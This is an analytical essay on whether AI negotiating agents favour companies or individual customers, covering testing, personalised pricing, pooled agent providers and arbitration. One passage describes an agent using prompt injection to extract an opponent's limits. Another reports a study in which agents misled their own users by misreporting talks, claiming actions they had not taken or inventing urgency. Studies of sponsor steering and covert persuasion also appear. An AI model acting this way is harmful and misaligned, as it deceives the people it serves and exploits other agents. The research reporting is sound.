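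In *Project Swap*, agents told to be hard and unsparing did a little better for their users, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2026. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted a book their user liked less so that every agent could get one for its user. Most people would want that from an agent that trades with their colleagues, but the internet customer probably doesn't want hers to make sacrifices for the phone company.

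Differences in how carefully people wrote their prompts could reconcile these results. The competition attracted people who were trying to win and had put thought into their prompts, while the employees in *Project Deal* mentioned their preferences in a short chat. A carefully written strategy may have a large effect even if a few words such as "be tough" have little. That would favour companies, since an internet company can pay someone to spend a month on a prompt and then use it for 100,000 renewals. A customer's agent provider could do the same for all its users, which would leave the customer with much less to write.

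### Will the gap close as models improve?

Some of the harm from using a weak model should disappear as cheap models improve. Once an agent never exceeds its budget, a stronger model can't do better at staying within it, and cheap models may soon reach that point. *LLMs better sellers than buyers*, a blog post about a benchmark with more than 110 negotiation tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 closed every deal in time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, ran out of time in nearly half. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, came second overall, ahead of GPT-5.2, so a customer with a cheap agent won't always have a bad one.

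Closing a deal is easier than getting a good price, though. The post's title also suggests that AI models may be generally better at selling than at buying. If so, a company that sells to customers would have an edge even when both sides use the same model, and better models might not fix this.

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, stronger models differed clearly from weaker ones in how often they reached a deal and how much of the available surplus they realised. Stronger models were also better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. The gap between models was much smaller once Liang and Xu counted the cost of delay. They call capability the "value-creation lever" because it mainly affected how much the two sides had to share.

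Models of the same generation also differ. In Bergemann and colleagues' tests, some conceded quickly and others slowly. *Project Swap* found in September 2026 that the choice of model still mattered. But nobody seems to have run the same test on several generations of models, so it is hard to say whether the price gap is shrinking.

Even a mediocre agent may bargain better than its user would. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperformed business students trained in negotiation, and few people who phone about their internet bill have such training. A customer who used to pay the list price could therefore gain from using an agent even if the company has a better one, particularly while the company still uses human clerks.

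The most capable general model may also not be the best negotiator. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining game. People and language models gained similar amounts. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive offers that the other players often rejected.

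That strategy suits a company much better than a customer. Suppose an aggressive offer earns the internet company $16 a month when a customer accepts, which happens 70% of the time, while a moderate offer earns $10 and everyone accepts it. The aggressive offer earns an average of $11.20, so the company should use it across its 100,000 renewals even though it would lose 30,000 customers. A customer who made a similarly aggressive offer would have a 30% chance of losing her internet service, so she might sensibly choose the moderate one even though it gains her less on average.

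Even if both sides eventually have excellent agents, the company can usually wait longer, so the customer may still get less than half the surplus.

### From colleagues to companies

The employees in *Project Deal* were nearly equal. Each had $100, most could both buy and sell, and nobody had written the other side's contract or could look up how hundreds of similar people had responded to an offer. In the simulated shops, the seller knew its costs but started each negotiation with no record of earlier customers. None of these experiments let one side gain experience across many deals, the advantage Galanter described.

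This makes them good tests of the model by itself. If prices change when the experimenters change only the model, the model is the likely cause. But the size of the effect may be different in a real renewal. Suppose the list price is $60 and the company's agent has no authority to go below $55. Even the best agent could then save the customer only $5 of the $20 surplus, so a strong agent would do little better than a weak one. In a lease, by contrast, the two sides might negotiate the rent, the deposit, the notice period and who pays for repairs. A weak agent could lose a little on each, and its user might not find out about the notice period until she tried to leave.

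Who ends up with the strongest agents is uncertain too. Vaccaro thinks capable models could give professional negotiating skills to people who never had the time to learn them or the money to hire a negotiator, but warns that these models could widen existing inequalities if the people and organisations with the most resources are the main users of the best models.

Agents can also attack each other, and the company has more to lose from this. In one negotiation in Vaccaro's study, an agent tried to get private information out of its opponent with a prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to get the other AI to follow them. If the internet company's agent did this to the customer's agent, the company would learn that she would pay $60, which is useful in one renewal. If her agent did it to the company's, she could learn that the company would accept $40. That number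 is also useful to the other 99,999 customers, and any one of them could post it online.

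## What does an organisation gain from data, tuning and repeated testing?

Even if the internet company and its customer both use the same AI model, the company can find out which ways of bargaining work, because it handles 100,000 renewals a year and can record how each one ends. It also has data on thousands of people like this customer, and can spread the cost of preparing its agent over every renewal.

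### How many negotiations a test takes

Suppose half of customers accept the company's offer of $58 a month and the other half leave. The company thinks a different opening message might raise acceptance to 51%. It can send each message to a random half of its customers and compare the results, but the two groups will differ a little by chance. To tell a real difference from chance, it needs this many negotiations for each message:

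**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²**

Here p1 is 0.50 and p2 is 0.51. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the messages are equally good. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first term is 7.84, the square bracket is 0.4999 and the denominator is 0.0001. The company therefore needs about 39,200 negotiations per message, or 78,400 in all.

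| Rise in acceptance | Negotiations per message | Time for a company with 100,000 renewals a year | Time for a customer with one renewal a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 9 months | 78,400 years |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 11 days | 3,120 years |
| 50% to 60% | 384 | 3 days | 768 years |
| 50% to 90% | 17 | 3 hours | 34 years |

A rise of one percentage point would mean 1,000 more renewals at $18 a month above the company's limit, or $216,000 a year, so it would be well worth finding. The customer couldn't detect even a very large difference from her own experience.

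Agents change every few months, though, so the result of a nine-month test might be out of date before the test ended. Only a very large company can find small improvements quickly. The grocery delivery company Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, and at that rate 78,400 orders take little more than two hours. Frequent testing also produces false positives. If a company tries 20 new messages that make no difference, about one will seem to work.

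The company can also tune its agent, which means training the model further on examples of what it should do. Recordings of past renewals can supply the examples, but they can also mislead. If clerks mostly offered discounts to angry customers, and angry customers often left anyway, a model trained on those calls might learn that discounts drive people away. The company can avoid this mistake by offering discounts to randomly chosen customers and comparing them with the rest.

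### Price tests on grocery shoppers

Instacart has run such tests on real customers. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) analysed the prices shown to 193 volunteers in several cities who put the same groceries from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time. Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items, and a dozen eggs at one store in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7%.

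The shoppers' age, income, sex and race didn't explain who saw which price. That fits Instacart's statement, reported in Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), that it assigned the prices at random. Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7% difference could cost a family about $1,200 a year, but that is the gap between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. With random prices, most of the difference would average out over a year.

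The tests can still cost shoppers money later, once the shops know how much they can charge. In advertising its pricing software, Instacart claimed that it raised a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. It also told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Instacart stopped offering price tests after the report came out, so a company's ability to run these tests may depend on customers not noticing them.

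### Practising against customers' agents

A company can learn from practice negotiations as well as from real customers. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT place most orders made by agents, so a company could prepare for most agent shoppers by studying those three products. It could open an account with each, pose as a customer and have its own agent bargain with them thousands of times. If each practice negotiation cost 10 cents, the 78,400 in the example would cost $7,840 and might take a weekend instead of nine months.

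Researchers already run similar tests. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) describes a study in which Buecheler and colleagues audited seven models and expressed the effect of sellers' cues as a price. For example, if a "bestseller" label sways an agent as much as a $3 discount does, the label is worth $3 to the seller. A company could use the same method to find out which labels work on which agent.

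*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by AI models. Half the renters had an AI assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers couldn't change their terms, but only $8.70 when they could. Sellers recovered part of their lost fees by raising the daily rate, even though they couldn't tell which renters had assistants.

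These sellers adapted by watching their own sales. A company that practised first could have its response ready before the first customer arrived. It could also look for tasks that customers' agents do badly. In Huang and Xiao's tests, assistants cancelled the add-on in time in 97% of rentals, but in just 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. But few of the simulated sellers put up such obstacles, and most chose instead to earn a badge for clear fees and easy cancellation, which attracted renters.

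Practice results also go out of date when an agent provider updates its product. An agent on a new test account may behave differently from a personal agent that has read its user's email for a year.

Customers' agents can prepare too. PYMNTS reports that the overall winner of the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues reasoned through its plan before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. An agent can do this with a good prompt and a little computing, without a record of past customers. The provider of a customer's agent could also practise against the internet company's agent, and would have a reason to if many of its users had contracts with that company.

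### Guessing what each customer will pay

Companies can also use personal data to guess the most each customer will pay. Critics call pricing on that basis surveillance pricing, while the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, calls it personalised pricing, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*.

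Suppose the internet company has three customers, who would pay up to $45, $52 and $60, and it would accept $40 from each. If it must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $52, and the first customer leaves. With data on each customer, it can roughly estimate each limit and charge a little less in case the estimate is too high.

| | One price | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who would pay $45 | leaves | pays $44 |
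| Customer who would pay $52 | pays $52 | pays $50 |
| Customer who would pay $60 | pays $52 | pays $57 |
| Company's profit | $24 | $31 |
| Customers' total gain | $8 | $6 |

*Monthly figures for a made-up company.*

Two of the three customers do better with personalised prices, but customers as a group do worse, because the third loses more than the other two gain.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) found the same pattern at ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs. ZipRecruiter charged small businesses $99 a month. In 2015 Dubé and Misra showed random prices to 7,866 new businesses, then used their answers on the sign-up form to estimate how each would respond to any price.

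The experiment showed that ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little. The most profitable single price was $327, which would cut the share of businesses that signed up from 25% to 12% but still raise profit by 55%. Personalised prices would raise profit by another 19%. ZipRecruiter therefore stood to gain more from learning what customers in general would pay than from estimating what each one would pay.

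Personalised prices would reduce business customers' total surplus by 25% compared with the single price of $327, or by 23% in an earlier version of the study (Dubé and Misra, 2017). Yet 63% of the businesses would pay less. Those paying more would mostly be larger businesses with full-time staff and good benefits.

But ZipRecruiter never charged $327, the higher price recommended on the basis of the experiment. Every personalised price was above the $99 that it had been charging, so the 63% would pay less than $327 but more than before. ZipRecruiter later raised its standard price to $249.

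The 19% and 25% are also predictions, and some of the personalised prices behind them exceeded $1,000. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to charge more than $499. With that cap, the predicted rise in profit shrank to 8% and the predicted fall in customers' surplus to 2%. A second experiment tested the capped prices on new businesses. ZipRecruiter earned $41.59 per business with personalised prices and $37.79 with a flat price of $249. The economists estimated an 87% chance that personalised prices were more profitable.

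AI agents could make this kind of pricing harder. Dubé and Misra thought ZipRecruiter's customers would answer the form honestly, partly because a business had to complete the whole form to see a price, which made it hard for software to compare prices. Agents can now fill in forms routinely, so one could submit several versions and see which answers raise the price, though false answers might break the site's terms.

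### Evidence of surveillance pricing

Companies have the data to personalise prices. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that retailers could tailor prices using a shopper's location, mouse movements and abandoned online baskets. Their evidence came from companies that help others set prices. The Record, a news site, noted that the evidence didn't show how extensively each of these companies profiled consumers.

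Much less is known about how often companies do this. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many people believe grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use surveillance pricing, but that public evidence is limited. One reporter changed a web browser's location and found that hotel sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix for the same New York rooms. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit alleging that it showed customers lower prices in the car park than in the store. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and several airlines, to answer questions about their use of personal data, and their answers may reveal more than journalists' tests can.

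The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that personalised pricing mostly means discounts for people who might not otherwise buy. It is right that companies have imperfect data. Even using every answer on the form, ZipRecruiter's personalised prices would have earned only 30% of what it could have earned by knowing the most each customer would pay. But a discount for one customer can come with a higher price for another, like the $57 in the example.

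Shopping through an agent might also hide some of the clues. A seller learns less about a buyer from mouse movements if software makes them, and an agent could check a hotel's price from several locations before booking. But a company that recognised the agent's user could still look up that person's past purchases.

### When two agents disagree about value

Earlier research on personalised pricing mostly assumed that a well-informed company makes an offer to a passive customer. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) gives both sides an agent. Each agent has its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer and a rule from its principal that it can't break.

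Suppose the company tells its agent to leave each customer 10% of the value of the service, and a customer tells her agent to accept nothing less than that 10%. These instructions would be compatible if both agents used the same value. But the company estimates from its data that the service is worth $65 a month to her, so its agent asks for 90% of that, $58.50. Her agent knows it is worth $60 to her and can pay at most 90% of that, $54. They make no deal, although the company would have accepted $40.

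In general, if the company promises a share a of the value and the customer requires a share b, the agents can agree only when:

**(1 − a) × company's estimate ≤ (1 − b) × customer's estimate**

If the two shares are equal, the deal fails whenever the company's estimate is the higher one. If the company had guessed $55, its agent would have asked for $49.50 and the customer would have got a bargain.

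The agents disagree about the value, so proof that the company followed its rule would not fix this. But if the company could prove from its own data that households like hers use far more data than they expect, her agent might raise its estimate. The deal would then go through, but she would pay more. Xie therefore distinguishes evidence that can justify a high price from evidence that the seller kept its promise.

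Better data doesn't always help the seller in this model. If buyers suspect that the seller is exploiting what it knows about them, they may give their agents stricter limits, and more deals fail. In one numerical example, a seller that can't prove restraint charges as much as it can, and the buyer insists on a large share of the value. When the seller can prove restraint, it charges less, the buyer relaxes its limit, and the seller's profit rises by 29% before the cost of providing the proof. Xie chose these numbers to show that such a shift is possible, so the example isn't evidence of how common it would be.

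In the model, a buyer's agent can also remember who made an excessive offer, even one it refused, and be less willing to deal with that seller again. People already do something similar. Xie cites an experiment in which customers who saw deep discounts on an item they had recently bought at full price placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. The effect was largest among the most valuable customers. An agent that remembers every price could make such comparisons routine, which would give companies a reason to keep their price differences small.

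### More agents and more computing

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways one party can have an advantage in agents. The first is availability, or whether someone can get and use an agent at all. The second is quality, which covers intelligence, speed, reliability, manner and access to other software. The third is quantity, or how many agents someone can run.

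More agents help most when they can do different things at once. The internet customer could send ten agents to ten rival companies and get every quote within minutes, but ten copies arguing with the same company would probably add little. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which groups of varied agents sometimes beat a single stronger one, while adding near-identical agents soon stopped helping. The company needs many agents because it has many customers, so having more agents doesn't by itself give it an advantage over any one customer.

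During a negotiation, the company and the customer have similar incentives to spend on computing. An extra $5 of computing is worthwhile for the customer if it lowers her price by more than 42 cents a month over a year, and for the company if it raises her price by the same amount. Before the negotiation, the company has a large advantage because it can spread the cost of preparation over many renewals. A $100,000 programme of testing and practice costs it $1 per renewal in the first year. The customer would have to pay for the whole programme herself, unless an agent provider shared the cost among its users.

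The company can also keep what it learns. Sharp and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which a dominant company's data improve its agents, better agents attract more customers, and those customers supply more data. They also describe how capable agents could instead become cheap enough for small companies to compete with large ones and for ordinary shoppers to compare every offer. Both could happen at once, since access to cheaper models doesn't include access to the company's records.

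### How much do companies' negotiators save?

Automated negotiations with suppliers, like Walmart's, should provide the best real-world evidence, but PYMNTS gives no figures for how much they save. The number of contracts can't show whether the AI got better terms than a human buyer would have. A company could find out by randomly assigning suppliers to an AI or a human negotiator, then comparing prices, delivery problems and how many suppliers still traded with it a year later.

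The delivery problems matter because a system that gets the lowest price from every supplier can harm suppliers the organisation depends on. PYMNTS cites Rohan Sharma's warning about an agent that renegotiates contracts at scale, follows its instructions perfectly and drives an essential supplier out of business. An organisation that tested the agent only on prices would count that result as a success.

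The ZipRecruiter experiments are better evidence on the value of testing, because the researchers set prices at random and then tested their recommended prices on new customers. But ZipRecruiter's customers could only accept the price they saw or leave. If they had used agents that could haggle or find a rival service, ZipRecruiter's gain might have been smaller.

### When the customer has the better agent

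A company may not use its best model for every customer. Suppose a stronger model costs an extra 30 cents per conversation and the internet company has 5 million conversations a year, mostly about slow routers and missing bills. Using the stronger model for all of them would cost an extra $1.5 million a year. The company might therefore use a cheaper model for routine contacts, while the customer's personal agent runs on a better one.

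That could help her dispute a $15 late fee, because a weak company agent might give up the fee too easily. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated shops, sellers with weak agents gave bigger discounts. It is less likely to help with her contract, because 30 cents is trivial to the company when a dollar a month is at stake. The company can send renewals to a stronger model, or forbid the cheap one to go below $55.

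Companies also want their agents to do more than bargain hard. Sharp and colleagues note that an aggressive manner can help in negotiation but hurt in customer service, where people expect politeness. If the internet company uses one agent for both jobs, it may choose a friendlier one that concedes more, while the customer's agent doesn't have to please the company.

Her agent may also know things the company's data can't show, such as a rival's offer in her inbox or her plan to move in three months. The company can only guess at these from what similar customers did, and its guesses will be worst for people whose circumstances have just changed.

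Those facts may be hard to keep private, though. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which an agent's conversation with a seller unintentionally reveals what its user would pay. The agent might ask only about the fastest plans, or mention that its user works from home. A company that had practised against the same agent could learn which questions usually come from customers who would pay more. The customer could protect herself by telling her agent less, but then it might choose the wrong plan.

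## Can an agent shared by millions of users make an individual a repeat player?

The internet company learns from 100,000 renewals a year and its customer from one. But her agent provider may have thousands of other users who renew with the same company. The argument that this could make her a repeat player has four parts:

- She has this kind of dealing once or rarely.
- Her agent provider handles many similar dealings for other users.
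- The provider learns from those dealings.
- She gets the benefit of what it learns.

An individual is a one-shotter because she lacks practice, and her agent's provider plausibly handles a large volume of transactions. Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral student at MIT, says human intermediaries often exist because they have done a transaction "many more times than the consumer ever will". He thinks AI agents fill the same role, according to LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*.

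Suppose 50,000 of Muse's 10 million or more users renew with this company each year. Muse's provider could then test two opening messages in those renewals, as the company does. Detecting a rise in its success rate from 50% to 55% would take about 3,120 renewals, or about three weeks.

Even more useful, the provider could learn without a test what prices the company has accepted from other users. If the company let 400 users renew at $45 last month, a user's agent has good reason to doubt that $57 is its lowest price. The company would lose much of the advantage of keeping its lowest price secret. The provider would know far less about a landlord with 40 flats, because few of its users would ever have rented from him.

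### Learning from other people's deals

It isn't clear whether any agent provider yet learns from its users' deals in this way. A negotiation can reveal a user's budget, address and plans to move, so privacy law or the provider's own promises may limit how it reuses the conversation. The provider can learn about prices from just the company, plan, date and final price, without anyone's name, but it needs more of the conversation to learn which arguments work. Even without names, a list of prices can identify people in a small group, as with the salaries that one employer agreed with its last five recruits.

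Asking permission would make the pool smaller. If only a fifth of the 50,000 users agreed, the three-week test would take almost four months.

Testing is also more awkward for the provider than for the company. The company can try a tough offer on 1,560 customers and accept that some will leave. If the provider tries a tough counter-offer on 1,560 users, some may lose a deal they needed so that later users can get a better one. A duty of loyalty might rule that out, as professional ethics does for lawyers. The provider could still test changes that pose little risk to users, such as the wording of a message.

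### Unions, class actions and clearing-houses

Sharing past prices would make the provider what Galanter called a clearing-house, a network through which one-shotters exchange information. He considered this a weak form of organisation and gave the example of a newspaper column that takes up readers' complaints. Such a column gives a company some reason to care about its reputation, but the readers still don't act together.

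Members of a trade union or a tenants' union do act together. Suppose the agents of all 50,000 users refuse to pay more than $50, and the users would leave if the company refused. The company has been charging everyone $58, which is $18 above its limit. If it refuses, it keeps only its other 50,000 customers and earns $900,000 a month above its limit. If it gives in and has to offer everyone else $50 too, it earns $1 million. The company therefore does better by accepting, whereas it did better by refusing a single customer because others might copy the demand.

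The threat works only if the users act together. A user who would rather pay $58 than switch has a reason to drop out, and someone who never joined may get the $50 price anyway. Galanter cited the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups find it hard to organise for this reason, unless they can compel members to take part or offer them something extra. An agent provider may find it easier because it already offers its users something else they want. But an agent that let its own user's internet service lapse for the sake of the group would be serving that user badly.

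Class actions, which combine many people's claims into one lawsuit, raise the stakes for the company in a similar way. It can afford to lose one claim, but perhaps not a million at once. Large numbers can also defeat the tactic of buying off the strongest claimants. Galanter quoted a lawyer for welfare claimants who said that when the welfare department buys out one case, no principle changes, but if it has to buy out a thousand, its practice changes even if the written law doesn't. The phone company could quietly refund Ana's $100 fee, but refunding all 10,000 customers would cost it the full $1 million it was trying to protect.

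A group strong enough to bargain with a company can also neglect its own members. Galanter noted that individual workers were often at a disadvantage against their own union in arbitration. The union had become a repeat player, while the worker with a grievance was still a one-shotter.

### What mass arbitration achieved

Mass arbitration is probably the best guide to how companies would respond if agents brought claims together. American companies used arbitration clauses to ban class actions, which the Supreme Court allowed. *Fighting Mass Arbitration* (Frankel, 2025) reports that lawyers for consumers and employees responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims, which exposed companies to millions of dollars in filing fees and led to large settlements.

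Mass arbitration works because companies pay more of the fees than claimants do. Legal 500's *Mass Arbitration* reports that filing 6,000 claims against the delivery company DoorDash cost the claimants' side an estimated $1.5 million ($250 per claim) and DoorDash $12 million ($2,000 per claim).

At those rates, if all 10,000 phone customers filed claims over their $100 charges, the company would owe $20 million in arbitration fees before an arbitrator had looked at any case. Refunding the whole $1 million would cost less, even if the company expected to win nearly every claim. ACC Docket, a magazine for corporate lawyers, complains that companies must pay high fees or settle regardless of the claims' merit. The customers can reply that nobody would arbitrate alone over $100, so without the pressure of fees the company would keep the money even if the charge was unlawful.

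The claimants' side still has to pay $2.5 million as its share of the fees, more than all the refunds are worth, so lawyers prefer larger claims. AI agents could find the customers and draft the claims cheaply, but they wouldn't reduce the filing fee.

Companies then rewrote their contracts. Frankel studied the clauses of 106 large consumer-facing companies and found that most now make people complete extra steps before starting arbitration. Some switched to arbitration providers with lower fees. Many require batching, in which arbitrators hear a limited number of similar claims before moving on to the next group. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a 2024 study that found some form of batching in more than 40% of clauses.

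Batching can make people wait years for a hearing. Arbitration takes a median of about 9.5 months, according to Public Citizen. If 1,000 customers had to go in batches of 30, one after another, and each batch took that long, the last customers would wait about 27 years. Courts don't accept every batching clause. The law firm O'Melveny advises companies that courts are more likely to strike down clauses that require endless rounds of test cases. It says courts generally uphold clauses that run batches at the same time, or that follow a few test cases with mediation for everyone.

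Some companies instead dropped mandatory arbitration, according to ClassActionU, a website about class actions. So pooling did change what companies do, though not always in the claimants' favour. Agents would easily handle some of the new obstacles that put off busy people, such as an extra form or a 60-day notice. But they can't speed up a queue, and the company can rewrite the contract again.

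### Whom does the provider need to please?

Galanter warned that a one-shotter's lawyer may care less about his client than about the courts, opponents and sources of business he will deal with again. A criminal defence lawyer has to get along with prosecutors. An injury lawyer negotiates with the same few insurers all year, and Galanter cited research showing that, for all but the largest claims, such a lawyer loses money by preparing a case thoroughly instead of settling early. Injury victims with specialist lawyers still recovered more than those with other lawyers or none, so a lawyer with divided loyalties can still benefit his client.

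An agent provider can have similar ties. Suppose the customer's agent is free, and a rival internet company pays the provider $100 for each new subscriber. The agent could renew her current contract at $50 a month, while the rival's equivalent plan costs $55. Moving her to the rival earns the provider $100 and costs her an extra $60 over a year. Advertising gives the provider a similar incentive.

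Unlike the lawyer's client, an individual who renews a contract once a year may use her agent every day, so the agent's provider has a reason to keep her happy. That protects her if she can tell when the agent has served her badly, but after a single renewal she usually has nothing to compare the deal with.

The conflict is sharper when one provider supplies agents to both sides. Suppose the internet company pays the provider $2 million a year for its agents, and 50,000 of the company's customers each pay the provider $10 a month for theirs. The customers together pay $6 million a year, but they are unlikely to leave en masse over slightly worse renewal terms. The company might well move its $2 million contract if the provider's consumer agents cost it too much.

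A shared provider could also keep some talks from failing. If it knew that the company would accept $40 and the customer would pay $60, it could suggest $50. But customers who knew it used their limits this way would have a reason to tell their agents a lower figure, and they would again lose some good deals. Pooling also makes a leak more harmful, because one provider holds the limits of thousands of people.

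### Evidence that AI systems will steer their users

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets in August. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) notes that the ads are most likely to appear when people ask what to buy. It also cites research that found ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity sharing user data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

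In their own audit, they asked several AI systems 117 real shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. A ChatGPT user therefore often gets what sounds like a friend's opinion, though this isn't evidence that advertisers influenced the picks.

AI models will often favour a sponsor if the company running them asks them to. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a travel assistant was told that its website had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. At the midpoints of those price ranges, that adds about $350 to the average fare.

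When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1%, and for two older OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for the table is an easy defence for anyone who knows about it, but it works only when the assistant has the better option to show. The experiment tested what models do when instructed, so it doesn't measure how often real providers give such instructions.

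Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested steering on 2,012 people choosing an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
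| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*People who noticed no bias count as zero in the last column.*

Putting sponsored books first barely changed how many people picked one. Persuasion nearly tripled the share who did, and labels made no statistically significant difference to this effect. The harm is less clear than when someone pays $5 a month too much for an internet plan. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no worse than the others, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered $1 instead.

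Steering can start before the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping agent to examine what happens when a platform chooses which questions to ask. If a sponsored plan is the fastest, the agent can ask how much speed matters and never mention contract length. The customer answers truthfully, and the agent recommends the plan that best fits her answers, even though she may be moving in the spring and need a shorter contract.

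### The shop's agent or your own

According to LaMontagne, Shahidi and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the shop or platform, like rented shoes at a bowling alley. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and works across many shops.

The shop's agent needs little setup and can draw on the shop's own data. It may have more experience with sales than any independent agent, but it works for the seller and might never mention that a competitor has a better product. The MIT researchers present this self-preferencing as a risk that follows from the shop's incentives, and they haven't measured how often it happens.

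An independent agent can compare different shops if they allow it access, but each shop can still influence what the agent sees. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests this with a simulated shop and a simulated lodging site. Each site uses ranking, design and selective information to promote products other than the user's best choice, while the products, prices and best choice stay the same. The difference in the agents' choices then shows how much the steering harms the user.

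An agent that is independent of the shop can still earn money from sellers. ChatGPT, for example, works across many shops, but sellers can pay to advertise in it. In the internet renewal, who built the agent probably matters less than whether anyone gets paid when she accepts a particular plan.

### Do people let their agents act?

Even a loyal provider that has learned from millions of deals can't help users who ignore its agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In each game, the whole group had access to one kind of AI help: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that acted without asking.

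When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% chose the delegate, and 21% wanted none of them. Players used the advisor for 55% of their offers and changed 29% of those suggestions, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. When deciding whether to accept an offer, players stuck with their first decision 96% of the time.

Groups with the delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier study without AI. After correcting for the fact that three kinds of help were tested, that difference could be due to chance. The advisor made almost no difference, although the same model powered all three. Suggestions took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which may have led people to act on their own. Because everyone in a group had the same tool, the experiment can't show who gains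 when one side's agent is better.

If customers edit their agents in the same way, they could lose the benefit of what the provider has learned. For example, the provider's records might show that an opening offer of $42 works, but a cautious customer could raise it to $52.

Users can also get a worse deal by leaving everything to the agent. In October 2026, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents whose user answered questions and approved the final deal. Another AI model played the user. Across 11,200 runs with eight models, involving the user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7%. A user who talked to the agent only at the start gained 7%, and one who kept replying "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

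Agents with an involved user conceded more slowly and made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. The gains came in games about dividing money or agreeing on a price or contract. There was no clear gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from the right trade. The chip game was also partly about finding such trades, which may be why stepping back seemed to help there. The simulated users were also endlessly patient and knew exactly what they wanted.

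In 14.3% of games, an agent misled its own user by misreporting the talks, claiming to have done something it hadn't, or inventing a reason to hurry. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept because the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading users didn't get them better deals. Pan and colleagues gave the agents no commission or lasting tie to the other side, so an agent can mislead its user even without a conflict of interest.

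Only one side in these games had a user present, and a renewal would probably work the same way. The customer can spend ten minutes telling her agent what she wants and check the offer before accepting it. The company can't have a manager do that for 100,000 renewals. But many people want an agent so that they don't have to spend that time.

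## Can agents end the profits companies make from customers' lack of time?

An agent can save its user money without bargaining well. If a customer has forgotten that she pays $12 a month for a meditation app, her agent only has to find the charge and cancel the subscription. The company doesn't have to agree, so having a stronger AI model is little help to it. The strongest argument that agents will help individuals rests on tasks like this, which people know how to do but never get round to.

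### What customers lose by being busy

Comparing prices takes time, so a company can charge more than its rivals and still keep many of its customers. Suppose the internet customer would need three hours to compare plans and switch, and she values her time at $25 an hour. Those three hours are worth $75 to her, so over a year the company can charge her up to $6.25 a month more than the best rival before she gains by leaving. If an agent does the work and needs only ten minutes of her attention, that margin falls to about 35 cents a month.

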